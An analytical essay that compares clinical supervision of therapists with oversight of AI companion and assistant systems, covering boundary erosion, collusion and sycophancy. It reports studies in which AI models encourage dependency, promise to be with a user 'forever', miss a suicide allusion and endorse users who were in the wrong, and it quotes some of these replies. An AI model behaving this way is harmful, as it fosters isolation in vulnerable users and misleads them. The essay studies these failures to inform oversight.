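# Clinical Supervision as a Model for Overseeing Long-Running Human-AI Relationships

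## Clinical supervision and the proposal to apply it to AI

Clinical supervision is a regular, formal arrangement in which another professional reviews a practitioner's (the supervisee's) work with clients. Counsellors, psychotherapists, psychologists and social workers receive it during training, and some continue for as long as they practise. It exists partly because a helper who sees one person for months can go wrong slowly. The work becomes comfortable, or the client starts to rely on the helper for everything, and neither notices because each week is much like the last. AI systems now hold conversations that last for months too, and in 2026 three health researchers proposed that someone oversee them roughly as supervisors oversee therapists. The merit of this proposal depends on what supervision involves, which varies more in practice than the proposal allows.

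### What happens in supervision

*The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of supervision in which the supervisee first offers "an account or recording of her work", then reflects on it, and then receives feedback and, where appropriate, guidance.

In an invented case, a counsellor has seen a recently divorced man every week for five months. She raises the case in supervision because the sessions have become pleasant but nothing in his life has changed. She describes the last few meetings and plays ten minutes of a recording. The supervisor asks when the tone changed and what she has stopped raising with him. They agree on something she will say to him next week; if she were a trainee, the supervisor could instruct her to say it. One of them writes a short note, and they return to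 it a month later.

Supervisors vary in how much of the work they see. Often they know only what the supervisee chooses to tell them. In "bug-in-the-eye" supervision, by contrast, the supervisor watches a session live and sends written comments to a screen that only the therapist can see. For trainees in the United States and Canada, minimum standards are set by the *Supervision Guidelines* (2020) of ASPPB, the association of the boards that license psychologists there. The supervisor reviews and approves the trainee's progress notes, observes at least one live or recorded session in each period of supervision, and stays reachable, or arranges a qualified stand-in, whenever the trainee is seeing clients. Clients must consent to the sharing of what they say. The supervisor also takes on legal responsibility for the work, and must step in or stop it if a client needs protecting. Records include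 the dates of the meetings and a summary of the supervisee's competence.

British practice requires less record-keeping. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) is the largest professional body for counsellors in the UK. BACP's *Supervision resources video transcript* explains that, under the previous edition of its rules, a supervisor's record could be minimal as long as it showed that supervision had taken place. The same guidance required supervisees to be open about difficulties in their work and not to "skirt over" them.

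Schreyer and colleagues list three functions of supervision: quality control, the maintenance and development of competence, and "the facilitation of effective practice". The third is vague, and other accounts refer more specifically to the practitioner's ability to keep working. BACP's *Ethical Framework 2026 Glossary of Terms* (2026) includes the "sustainability and resilience of the supervisee" in its definition of supervision, and *Developing psychotherapists' competence through clinical supervision* (Schofield and Grant, 2013) describes supervision as a key method for avoiding burnout. One meeting therefore has to check the care a current client is getting, make the supervisee better with future clients, and keep a person who listens to distress all day fit to continue. It is less clear whether clients benefit, since the pooled trials show only a small effect on symptoms that is not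 statistically significant.

Supervisors of trainees also help decide who enters the profession. *Guidelines for Clinical Supervision in Health Service Psychology* (Goodyear, 2015) gives the American Psychological Association's 2014 definition, under which supervision provides "a gatekeeping function for entry into the profession".

Supervision is easily confused with several related practices. A line manager looks after workload, hours and the employer's interests. BACP requires supervision to be independent of line management, presumably because people admit mistakes more readily to someone who does not control their job. American training rules put more weight on the supervisor's authority. Depending on the trainee's level, ASPPB expects the supervisor to own, work for or hold a contract with the organisation that employs the trainee. In personal therapy the practitioner is the client,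 whereas a supervisor discusses the practitioner's feelings only where they bear on the work. Consultation is advice on a case from a colleague with no continuing authority over the practitioner. The practitioner may ignore the advice, and nobody checks. Case review is a structured examination of one client relationship over its whole course, which an ordinary supervision hour rarely has time for because it covers several clients.

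Professionals use these terms loosely. In *Defining and Understanding Clinical Supervision*, Milne and Watkins (2014) point out that "management" supervision and clinical "case" supervision are different practices with different definitions. Schofield and Grant note that experienced therapists often call their own supervision "peer consultation".

### Career-long in some places, finished at the licence in others

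The requirements differ more by country than by profession. In the UK, they continue after qualification. BACP's *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* (2026) commits members to regular supervision suited to their experience, training and caseload, and to an agreement with the supervisor about who holds key responsibilities for clients. It became mandatory on 3 November 2026, according to BACP's *Preparing for the 2026 Ethical Framework*. Under BACP's *How much supervision should I have?*, accredited members who are seeing clients must have at least an hour and a half of supervision per calendar month, however few clients they have. BACP recommends the same amount for other qualified members, or whatever is adequate to their needs. Trainees need one hour for every eight hours of counselling, with a meeting every two weeks.

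Other registers use nearly the same figure. A college of the UK Council for Psychotherapy (UKCP) normally expects registered practitioners who work with adults to have at least an hour and a half of supervision a month, and more if they have over about 40 client hours. The NCPS, another British counselling register, sets an average of an hour and a half a month in its *Membership categories & criteria*. In Ireland, the IACP's *Supervision requirements for accredited members* requires a meeting at least once a month while a counsellor is seeing clients. These are all conditions of membership or registration, so they bind only people who have joined.

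Australia is somewhere in between. Schofield and Grant reported in 2013 that supervision had recently become a career-long requirement for psychologists and psychiatrists there. But supervision may be lighter for fully registered psychologists. *Guidelines for supervision* (2025), from the HPCA, which supports health regulators in New South Wales, equates supervision at that stage with peer consultation. Mandated supervision is for practitioners under conditions imposed by a council, board or tribunal.

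In the United States, supervision is mainly a requirement for getting a licence. ASPPB recommends two years and at least 3,000 hours of supervised experience before a psychologist qualifies, and defines a licence as authority for "the autonomous practice of psychology". Its guidelines provide for supervising a licensed psychologist only under a disciplinary order, but they also cover practitioners licensed below doctoral level, so some people are still supervised after they are licensed. The American Psychological Association's revised guidelines (APA, 2025) concern the supervision of students.

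California's rules follow the same pattern across professions. Under the California Code of Regulations, supervised experience prepares trainee psychologists for independent practice "once they become licensed". Marriage and family therapists need 3,000 hours over at least 104 weeks, according to *Supervised Experience* by CAMFT, their state association. CAMFT says clinical social workers also need at least 104 weeks of supervised experience before they can be licensed. An American psychologist with twenty years in private practice may well have nobody reviewing the work, which is normal under the licensing system.

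### Systems that remember, and filters that do not

A companion system, such as Replika, is an AI product built for ongoing social or emotional interaction. An assistant system, such as ChatGPT, is a general-purpose product that some people also use for support or company. Both run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce replies.

Conversations with one person do not ordinarily change the underlying model. The model works from a context window, the text it can take into account at once, which holds the operator's instructions and the current conversation. Continuity between sessions comes from stored memory. The product saves facts or summaries about the user and later puts them back into the context window. A system can therefore ask in June about an illness the user mentioned in March when its context window contains perhaps two lines about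 March and nothing about how that conversation went. If the product saves a note that the user dislikes being contradicted, that note may soften every later reply, even though nobody has altered the model.

Operators commonly use classifiers to screen conversations. These models score a user's message, or a reply before it is sent, and block or flag it if the score passes a threshold. They are suited to messages that are dangerous in themselves, such as a request for a suicide method.

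Suppose someone tells a companion system every evening about a quarrel with her sister. Each reply is warm and takes her side. After three months she no longer phones her sister, and she checks most decisions with the system first. A classifier that scores each message and acts when the score exceeds a threshold could miss this harm, because it comes from the whole sequence of messages, each of which may deserve a low score. Lowering the threshold does not help much, since a threshold low enough to catch the fortieth sympathetic reply would also catch sympathetic replies to people who are doing fine. Scoring whole conversations is better than scoring single messages, but any one of the ninety evenings would still look kind on its own.

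### The proposal

Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) start from this gap in *Alignment Plausibility* and list harms that may build up over weeks and months: a weaker sense of agency, dependency that displaces human relationships, avoidance that the system reinforces, and distorted beliefs that it mirrors back. None of these harms can be traced to a single dangerous response or conversation. They argue that developers have worked on acute harms such as suicide and self-harm because those are visible and carry legal exposure, while systematic monitoring of other psychological outcomes remains rare. Commercial pressure adds to the problem, since both helpfulness and engagement favour keeping a conversation going over the friction that good psychological support often needs.

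Society uses ethical codes, training and supervision to gain confidence in human clinicians. The proposed remedy applies three matching levels to AI.

The first level is stated values. Some developers already write a "constitution", a document of principles that guides a model's training. Williams and colleagues consider the existing ones too general for clinical purposes. A constitution may mention user wellbeing without specifying that the model should gently challenge a distorted belief or withhold reassurance that feeds a user's avoidance. They want a clinical constitution written with help from the professions and people with lived experience.

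As the proposal describes training, a judging model applies the constitution in place of people, and a reward model then learns to imitate the judge. If the same commercial incentives shaped the judge, alignment is "effectively supervising itself". The proposal is to reward clinically appropriate friction and involve clinicians in the judging.

Supervision belongs to the third level, oversight during use. Williams and colleagues want developers to track how interactions evolve across sessions, look for growing dependency or boundary erosion (the gradual loosening of a helper's role and limits through small exceptions), and define a route for reporting and acting on what they find. Developers would then present all three levels to a regulator as a structured argument that the system can be trusted. Williams and colleagues call this argument alignment plausibility, by analogy with the biological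 plausibility that regulators expect behind a new health product.

Proponents argue that oversight should resemble clinical supervision more than content moderation because supervision follows a relationship over time, while moderation usually judges single messages. Supervision also comes with a regular schedule, a named person to answer to, and a way to escalate problems. They add that no amount of internal skill fully replaces an outside observer, because use will bring up patterns that nobody foresaw. They also argue by elimination that a developer can claim a system is incapable of harm, that outside controls prevent the harm, or that the system can be trusted even where it is capable of harm. A model that talks to distressed people is plainly capable of harming them, and filters miss harm that accumulates, so only the claim of trust is left.

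The argument about timescale seems right, but it does not establish a need for supervision. A classifier that read months of conversation would satisfy it and would still be a kind of moderation. Supervision adds a requirement that someone check at regular intervals and act on what they see. The proposal also offers little evidence of drift, meaning gradual change in how a system responds that no single exchange reveals. Williams and colleagues state that a well-trained model "will still drift during deployment" and cite a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that compared successive versions of ChatGPT. That study shows that updates change a model, which matters, but it does not show a system changing within one relationship. Williams and colleagues also concede that the science for measuring alignment does not yet have the depth of physiology or pharmacology, but they argue that a demanding standard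 would push developers to build it.

Williams and colleagues call clinical supervision "a universally applied, system-level process" and write that "even the most capable clinicians require it". This description is close to true for trainees and fair for qualified counsellors on the British registers, but wrong for licensed American psychologists.

The error matters because a developer could accept the analogy and follow the American version, testing the model hard before release, letting it operate unsupervised, and bringing in a supervisor only after something has gone badly wrong. To rule that out, the case for continuous oversight has to rest on facts about AI instead of on professional custom. For example, an update can change a model's manner overnight for all its users, which does not happen to psychologists, and one behavioural fault in a widely used model affects far more people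 than any single clinician will ever see.

A deeper difficulty is that the comparison treats the AI system as the supervisee, but in Williams and colleagues' worked example, a fictional product called TheraGPT, the developer does the learning. It uses the findings of oversight to revise the product's values and training. A human supervisee reflects, admits to difficulties, and carries the correction into next week's session. In *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*, a work group report for an American society of psychotherapists, Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues (2026) hold that final responsibility must stay with a qualified human, because even a model with a complete transcript of the therapy would have "nothing at stake" in how the patient fares. If supervision works by influencing someone who feels answerable, it has little to influence in an AI system. Yet some of what supervisors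 do, such as reading the notes, observing a session or stopping the work, does not obviously depend on the supervisee's conscience. It remains unclear which parts of supervision protect patients, and whether those parts need a human supervisee.

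## Boundary erosion in helping relationships

Williams and colleagues want developers to look for boundary erosion, among other things, in AI systems. The idea comes from psychotherapy but is much younger than the field. Freud lent patients books, gave them presents and, at least once, a meal, and he analysed his own daughter. The American psychiatrists Thomas Gutheil and Glen Gabbard wrote in the 1990s that such behaviour was no longer acceptable, and they supplied much of the vocabulary that therapists and their critics now use to discuss boundaries.

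Gutheil and Gabbard's *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (1993) uses "boundary crossing" as a neutral term for any departure from the usual limits of therapy, and "boundary violation" for a harmful one. Their 1998 paper, *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings*, defines a boundary as the "edge" of appropriate behaviour and limits "crossing" to departures that do no harm and may help. According to the 1998 paper, therapist and patient can usually discuss a crossing afterwards, while a violation tends to go undiscussed, often recurs, and harms or exploits the patient.

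At the end of a frustrating session, one therapist in the 1998 paper let slip that she was about to visit her sick mother. She realized at once that she had burdened the patient. When she came back, she raised it with him, and he said that his own mother had always confided her problems to him, which gave them something useful to work on. Telling him her troubles every week and never discussing it would have been a boundary violation, even though any single remark might have been the same as this one.

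### Where the edges are

Gutheil and Gabbard examine possible boundary crossings area by area. They treat role as the essential area and test it by asking, "Is this what a therapist does?" Writing a letter on a patient's behalf can pass this test, but one therapist went too far by writing to rebuke a patient's employer for piling on work.

Time boundaries cover when sessions happen and when they end. One psychiatrist saw an inpatient from two to six in the morning, citing scheduling problems, and the relationship later became sexual. Home visits, lunches and conversations in parked cars raise the question of place. Meeting outside the office can also be appropriate, as when one analyst attended the funeral of a patient's first child and the patient found it supportive.

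A therapist's fee marks the relationship as work. A therapist may decide to treat someone for free and say so, but if the therapist silently lets the bill mount up, there is usually an unspoken conflict about money. Gifts can have hidden meanings too. When a client began to cry, one therapist handed her a tissue in a tooled leather case and impulsively told her to keep the case. In supervision, the therapist came to see the gift as a bribe to head off the anger just under the client's sadness. Supervision can uncover motives like this when the supervisee brings the right detail.

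Clothing matters less, and Gutheil and Gabbard think people make too much of it. One patient's complaint included that the top two buttons of a therapist's shirt were undone. Language includes tone of voice and the use of first names, which can convey warmth or a false friendship. Self-disclosure ranges from using a harmless illustration to discussing the therapist's dreams, finances and family troubles. They put the prudent limit on physical contact at about a handshake, but allow that a therapist should probably not fend off a hug at the end of seven successful years of therapy.

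### The slippery slope

Sexual misconduct by therapists usually begins with lesser boundary crossings. The sequence that Gutheil and Gabbard describe starts when therapist and patient move from last names to first names. Personal conversation then intrudes on the work. Pats on the shoulder turn into hugs, and the two start to meet outside the office. Sessions over lunch, sometimes with alcohol, lead to dinners, films and finally intercourse. Each step goes only a little further than the one before, so the therapist never faces a decision that looks like the decision to sleep with a patient.

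Some therapists who cross boundaries with clients are not looking for sex. Dickeson's master's thesis, *Boundary Violations* (2019), reviews the evidence for Gabbard's types of offending therapist. One type is predatory, another falls in love, and a third is so devoted to the client that he cannot refuse anything. He lets sessions run over, gives out his personal phone number and agrees to meet outside appointments, always because he believes this client's situation is special. By the end, the client has a great deal of leverage over him, and sex is the only concession he has not yet made.

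A supervisor can look for the early steps, such as a practitioner making an exception for one client that she makes for nobody else, or ceasing to treat the sessions as work. Gutheil and Gabbard recommend thinking carefully about any departure from one's usual practice, writing down the reasons, and routinely consulting a respected colleague.

Therapists can also audit themselves. In 1990 the psychiatrists Richard Epstein and Robert Simon published the Exploitation Index, a list of questions for therapists to ask themselves about their current behaviour with patients, as an early warning indicator. A self-audit is cheap and private, so people may answer it more honestly than they would answer a boss. But it relies on the judgement that is in doubt, and a therapist who has convinced himself that an exception is justified can do the same when he fills in the form. *This Couldn't Happen to Me*,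 an overview of sexual misconduct in psychotherapy, attributes part of the problem's persistence to denial. The index may also be hard to obtain. *Assessing the unwanted*, a systematic review of instruments that measure therapy's negative effects, left it out of the main analysis because the reviewers could not find the full text in the common databases.

### How much a crossing tells a supervisor

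Proponents of the slope argument started from cases of misconduct and worked backward, finding that smaller boundary crossings had nearly always come first. This does not show that crossings usually lead to violations, which matters for anyone who wants to build a monitor on the argument.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 therapists, ten commit violations, all after earlier crossings. Another 490 make crossings and harm nobody, and the remaining 500 do neither. Someone who studies only the ten violators will find crossings in every case, so the progression from crossing to violation will seem inevitable. But when a supervisor learns of a crossing, her supervisee is one of 500 therapists who have made crossings, of whom ten go on to a violation. The risk is therefore 2%. That is double the 1% risk for therapists in general, but a supervisor who assumes a violation will follow will be wrong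 in 98% of cases.

Kroll (2001), in *Boundary Violations*, makes this objection without the arithmetic. He accepts that erosion precedes most sexual misconduct, but asks how many therapists routinely make boundary crossings and never exploit anyone. He also cites a survey in which almost 70% of psychologists used self-disclosure as a technique at least sometimes. If 700 of the 1,000 hypothetical therapists disclose things about themselves, including all ten violators, then about 1.4% of those who disclose are violators, barely above the 1% average for the whole group.

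The same arithmetic also partly supports the slippery-slope argument. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 therapists ever have dinner with a patient, and the ten violators are among them. Then half of the therapists who have dinner with a patient are violators. Rare, late steps are much more informative than common, early ones, and a supervisor can presumably learn more from several steps with the same client than from any one of them. But the real proportions are unknown, and even a good predictor may not be a cause. Banning first names might not stop a therapist who would have found another way to get close.

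Character is also a poor guide to who will commit sexual misconduct. Dickeson compared questionnaire scores from healthcare providers facing discipline for it with scores from ordinary male psychologists and found broadly similar profiles. He doubts that anyone could confidently predict who will offend.

Kroll also complains that this literature counts only one kind of failure, although therapists also harm patients by being cold. He describes a trainee analyst who kept so strictly to neutrality that he could not respond to a patient's distress about her seriously ill baby. He still did not ask about the child at the next session, and she quit. Kroll also cites Constance Dalenberg's study of trauma patients, who were more distressed by therapists' unexplained refusals to share anything or to allow nonsexual touch than by limited disclosure. He admits that patients' reports have obvious limits,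 but they are at least evidence from the patient's side. More fundamentally, he objects that much of what Gutheil and Gabbard call crossing is ordinary technique in other schools of therapy, and therefore does not cross a boundary.

Gutheil and Gabbard agreed with some of this. In their 1998 paper, they warned that the profession had overreacted and that licensing boards were applying boundary theory as a checklist. In one case, a doctor telephoned a patient at home because she had sobbed in his office over several family deaths, and she reported him for the call. In another, a community case manager, whose job was to help a patient with practical matters, took the patient to appointments and to the beach, and the board held the case manager to the standard of a psychoanalyst. Gutheil and Gabbard urged regulators to judge each case in context.

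This seems right, and it changes what response a crossing justifies. A 2% risk is a good reason to ask someone why she made the exception, but a poor reason to discipline her. A supervisor can ask with almost no harm to the client. An automatic system that blocks every crossing would be more like the licensing board than a supervisor.

### What the areas become for an AI system

The case manager's story applies to AI products because they also have different jobs, and a system's role has to be defined before anyone can say the system has left it. An affectionate message is strange from a tax assistant but expected from a companion system sold as a romantic partner. Holding both to a psychotherapist's standard would repeat the board's mistake. Erosion is clearest when a product's role changes without the user or the developer deciding that it should, as when a fitness coach becomes a friend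 over several weeks and then a partner.

A therapy session ends after about an hour, so a client's call at two in the morning stands out as unusual. An AI system is always available, so there is no time limit to erode unless a developer builds one. The same is true of place, since users can talk to the system anywhere, including in bed.

A therapist's fee reminds both people that the relationship is work, and Gutheil and Gabbard note the view that the fee is the only material reward a therapist should get from the relationship. Payment may have the opposite effect in a companion product, which can charge for closeness, for instance by reserving romantic conversation for subscribers. The company then has a financial reason to encourage what a therapist's supervisor would question. Gifts mostly raise the same problem, because a virtual present for the character is a purchase from its maker.

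Boundaries around language carry over from therapy to AI systems almost unchanged. A model can produce pet names and an intimate tone as easily as a person can, and a text conversation consists of little besides language. Self-disclosure also carries over, but an AI system that describes a childhood is making it up, and whether it has feelings to report is at best an open question. A therapist's true disclosure, such as mentioning that her mother is sick, can help a patient feel less alone. An invented life history is harder to defend, except in role play that the user has knowingly chosen.

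Physical contact and clothing have no direct counterpart in human-AI relationships, apart from touch described in words and an avatar's appearance. In therapy, the late steps of boundary erosion are most visible in these areas. A therapist's colleagues might notice a dinner or a hug, but an AI system's boundaries erode entirely within the conversation, so only someone who reads it can see this happening.

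A therapist's boundaries protect her evenings and family as well as the patient, so she has a selfish reason to keep them. If she is tired and wants to go home, she will eventually end the session. An AI system has no private life to defend and nothing to lose when a user asks for more. But the role its developer set can erode, and so can the user's own limits: how much time she gives the system, what she tells it, and whether she keeps some decisions and some affection for other people. Of Gabbard's types, the system most resembles the therapist who cannot refuse, though it does not get exhausted.

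The test of whether the two parties can discuss a boundary crossing is also hard to apply when one of them remembers little. The therapist with the sick mother repaired her mistake because she remembered it a week later and understood what it had meant. A system that stores a line or two about each conversation may record that the user likes being called "darling" but not how that began.

Developers are still responsible when the user starts the boundary erosion. Psychiatric Times' *Boundary Concerns in Clinical Practice* states that a patient may initiate a transgression, but the clinician remains responsible for preventing it. So it matters how AI systems respond when a user pushes a boundary.

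### Simulated users who keep pushing

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November, tested this on eight models that consumers could use for free in April 2026. A ninth model, Claude Sonnet 4, played the user as one of four characters, including a 22-year-old student and a recently widowed 58-year-old retiree. It opened with something ordinary, such as a homework question, then escalated by treating the system as a person, by expressing growing attachment to it, or by handing over decisions and letting it replace human company. A fourth condition combined all three, and a control condition included none. Five runs of each combination produced 800 conversations of at most 12 exchanges each.

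Two AI judges scored every reply from 0 to 3: 0 for keeping a boundary, 1 for a neutral reply, 2 for mildly reinforcing the user's behaviour and 3 for actively reinforcing it. One judge was the Claude model that had played the user, and the other was GPT-5.2. The scale measures how a system handles the relationship, which is different from sycophancy, since a model can flatter a user's mathematics without presenting itself as a close friend.

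On the Claude judge's scores, six of the eight models, all but the two Claude models, reinforced the user significantly more under combined pressure than in the control condition. All eight gave way to some extent when the user pushed only on personhood or only on attachment. Averaged over all five conditions, the two Claude models scored 0.14 and 0.26, the two GPT models 0.39 and 0.40, the two Gemini models 0.80 and 0.82, and the two Grok models 0.82 and 0.99. Even the highest average is only about neutral because the averages include the calm conversations. By the twelfth exchange of the combined condition, the Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 1.5, while both Claude models scored below 0.5.

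The worst replies are easy to recognise as boundary problems. Grok 4.1 Fast told a user who was handing over decisions, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." Gemini 3 Flash told the widower that he was never "gone" from its perspective.

The ranking of the eight models looks solid because the GPT judge put them in almost exactly the same order as the Claude judge, whose top marks for Claude models could otherwise raise suspicions of bias. The effect sizes look unreliable because they differed between the judges. The Claude judge gave a score of 0 to 52% of replies, while the GPT judge did so for only 9%. The GPT judge's scores in the control condition were therefore higher, which left less room for an increase. By its scores, only four of the eight models rose significantly under combined pressure, and the gap between the best and worst model was 2.4-fold, compared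 with about sevenfold by the Claude judge's scores. The judges disagreed about the direction of the effect in seven of 24 matched comparisons. Nobody has yet checked the scores against human raters.

Models from the same company behaved similarly regardless of size. Singh and colleagues infer that later training, when a company shapes the model's manner, matters more than size. If so, whether a model keeps boundaries is largely up to its developer.

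The simulated users' instructions gave them a deep need to escalate and told them to continue even when the system suggested talking to a friend or a professional. Many real people would accept that suggestion. The benchmark therefore measures how well a system holds its role under pressure, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary use erodes that role. It also doesn't cover cases where the system starts the escalation.

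### Losing the assistant role

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked inside models instead of grading their replies. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open-weight models whose learned parameters anyone can download, each play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost. They recorded each model's activations, the internal values it computes while it produces text. They then subtracted the average activations across the characters from the average for the model's normal helpful manner. The difference is a direction inside the model, which they call the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual role.

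They then simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 exchanges per conversation. The models stayed in role when helping with coding and writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. All three models drifted in this way, whichever of three AI systems played the user. Disclosures of emotional vulnerability were among the messages that moved the models furthest from their role, so models seem least able to stay in role with the people who most need them to.

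In one case study, a user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and began to withdraw from other people. Qwen presented itself as a companion who would always listen. When the user said they would never talk to anyone else again, it replied "I will be with you forever" and promised never to ask them to change. It also missed a possible allusion to suicide. A therapist's supervisor would recognise the pattern, although no therapist could keep a promise to be with a client forever.

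Leaving the role did not always lead to harm. In a separate test on harmful requests, distance from the assistant role correlated only moderately with harmful answers (between 0.39 and 0.52). The character also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. As a remedy, Lu and colleagues kept the activations from falling below a normal level along the axis. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to role-play tricks by nearly 60% with no loss of ability on the tests they ran. When they replayed the conversation about trauma with this limit, Qwen was still supportive but also suggested turning to other people.

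Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written and less on where the model was before, which matters for the slope argument. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one run, Qwen began as a broker of insider information. A series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to its normal role, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

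A therapist who has started hugging a patient finds it hard to stop, because the patient now expects it. These models seem to have less of a habit to break. The escalation may come mainly from the user, who reads a warm reply, writes a more intimate message and gets a warmer one back. AnthroBench, an earlier benchmark that Singh and colleagues cite, offers some evidence against this, because humanlike behaviour in one reply made more of it likely in the next. But that result does not separate the model's own tendency to continue from the effect of the user's reaction. A cleaner test would give two copies of a model identical messages after only one of them had made an early boundary crossing. If the user does drive most of the escalation, whoever reviews these conversations should read the user's messages at least as closely as the system's.

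Both studies used short conversations. Someone who sends a companion system 40 messages a day would exceed either study's limit by midday. Some of the simulated users in *CoMPASS* could write as though weeks had passed, but each exchange was still a single conversation. Neither study therefore shows what happens when a product saves a summary of an intimate conversation and starts the next day from it. Singh and colleagues expect longer conversations to erode boundaries further. In a run of 36 exchanges, one of the Grok models called the user "my beloved" and supported the user's choice to live entirely for the model. But this was a single run with a user designed to escalate, and a real relationship might just as easily level off after a few weeks.

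## Collusion between helper and client

In therapy, collusion is an unspoken arrangement in which helper and client both avoid what the work requires them to face. A therapist can keep every boundary and still fail a client in this way. Collusion is harder to notice than boundary erosion because nothing unusual has to happen. The nearest idea in AI research is sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its responses less accurate or helpful. Williams and colleagues conflate the two when they ask for AI that puts honest engagement ahead of "collusive validation". The two overlap, but either can occur without the other.

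### The subject that never comes up

*Focus on the blind spots of clinician-patient interactions* (Deliyanidis, Stiefel and colleagues, 2024) reviews 80 publications on collusion in general medicine. One concerned consultations to prevent harmful behaviour by pregnant women with obesity, in which clinicians and patients discussed various risk factors but not obesity.

Appointments like these could look excellent. Suppose a midwife asks about smoking, alcohol and sleep, remembers the name of the patient's older child, and stays five minutes late to answer a question about vitamins. The next appointment goes just as well, but neither of them mentions the patient's weight. The midwife dreads sounding cruel, and the patient, who has been lectured about her weight since she was twelve, dreads another lecture. Neither decides to avoid the subject, but the moment never seems right, and they still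 haven't discussed it when she is eight months pregnant.

Deliyanidis and colleagues define collusion strictly, as people becoming locked into a joint defence against an unresolved issue that they share but are not aware of, such as control, loss or dependency. An anxious patient who clings to a therapist and a therapist who gets angry because she feels invaded are not colluding, because the patient's difficulty is with separation and the therapist's is with intimacy. The psychoanalyst Henry Dicks introduced the term to describe couples, and one case in the review is a marriage between two people who had been neglected as children. The husband constantly sought attention and the wife constantly gave it. This worked until she fell ill and needed care that he could not provide, and she left him.

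Other writers use the word more loosely. Most of the medical articles in the review apply it to keeping bad news from a patient, which is often a conscious choice. *Sabotage, feeding and collusion after bariatric surgery* (2025) describes a spectrum from deliberate words and actions to unconscious patterns, and cites a view of collusion as a fairly benign way to avoid conflict, often out of kindness. The medical cases all involve avoidance, usually of anxiety. Only this looser sense could apply to an AI system, because it doesn't require settling whether a language model has an unconscious.

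One way to tell collusion from simple error is to see how the helper responds when a colleague points out the missing subject. A midwife who forgot will raise it at the next appointment, while a colluding midwife will have reasons to wait, such as that the patient is fragile or that the dietitian has probably covered it. Deliberate validation also leaves things out, but a therapist who spends a whole session only acknowledging a client's grief can explain why and say when she means to move on.

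Empathy would help the midwife bring up weight gently, because she would understand the patient's shame. In collusion, that understanding becomes her reason not to mention weight at all. Collusion is most easily confused with a good working alliance, therapists' term for a bond together with agreement on the goals and methods of the work. The midwife and her patient have the bond and never disagree, but they have dropped one of the goals without saying so.

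Collusion can also occur without warmth. In another case from the review, a patient with an intense fear of separation asked for assisted suicide. The oncologist, who had the same fear, harshly rejected the request instead of exploring it. Although they disagreed completely, both avoided talking about the fear. *Psychotherapy with Suicidal Patients* (2019) describes a bleaker form of collusion, in which a worn-down therapist starts to accept the patient's belief that nothing can help. A monitor that checked only for flattery would miss both cases.

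### Why neither of them reports it

The pregnant patient has nothing to complain about, since the midwife was kind at every appointment. The midwife's notes are accurate, but a supervisor who relies on them will learn only what the two discussed, not what they left out. Satisfaction surveys may make things worse. Deliyanidis and colleagues cite the idea that collusion between likeable patients and enthusiastic staff inflates the scores. They also write that colluders often sense that something is getting out of hand, or that they are not acting as they usually do, but cannot work out why.

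A therapist's feeling that the work is going well is weak evidence too. *Improving the therapist's metacognition and capacity to intersubjectively attune with a patient* (2023) describes a therapist, Judy, who wrote notes right after each session with her patient Patricia. For two months Judy had the impression that they were cooperating. In the third month, she suggested that Patricia's harsh judgements of her professors and colleagues resembled her judgements of herself. A few hours later Patricia texted that she wanted to suspend the therapy because she believed Judy had spoken ill of her to the professors. Judy asked for supervision only after the next session left her confused. The first two months may not have been collusive, but Judy's notes and impressions had not prepared her for Patricia's reaction.

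An outsider has a better chance of noticing the collusion because she doesn't share the need to avoid the subject. She can compare what the client came for with what the sessions have covered, and ask about the gap. Deliyanidis and colleagues say that a collusion can end through insight gained in supervision, but may otherwise end in a rupture, as the marriage did. A supervisor can also fall into the same avoidance as the supervisee, which is one form of what supervisors call parallel process. Deliyanidis and colleagues admit that they might collude with the clinicians they study.

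### Sycophancy and the missing person

The Decoder, a technology news site, gives a small example of sycophancy. Someone asked whether it was all right to have hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

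In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's community had ruled that the writer was in the wrong. In a third set of statements, about harmful acts such as faking a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed 47%.

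They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight exchanges with a model that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a written scenario. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Making the tone warmer or more mechanical did not significantly change these judgements, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply.

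Sycophancy most resembles collusion in an exploratory analysis, which found that the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Flattery may therefore cause some of its harm by leaving things out, as the midwife's kindness did.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the one-point gap may therefore come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves. In the live experiment, nobody knew whether the participants had been at fault, so the result shows that the model influenced them but not that it misled them. "Dependence" in the title is also a strong word for people's stated willingness to come back after one conversation, which is what Cheng and colleagues measured.

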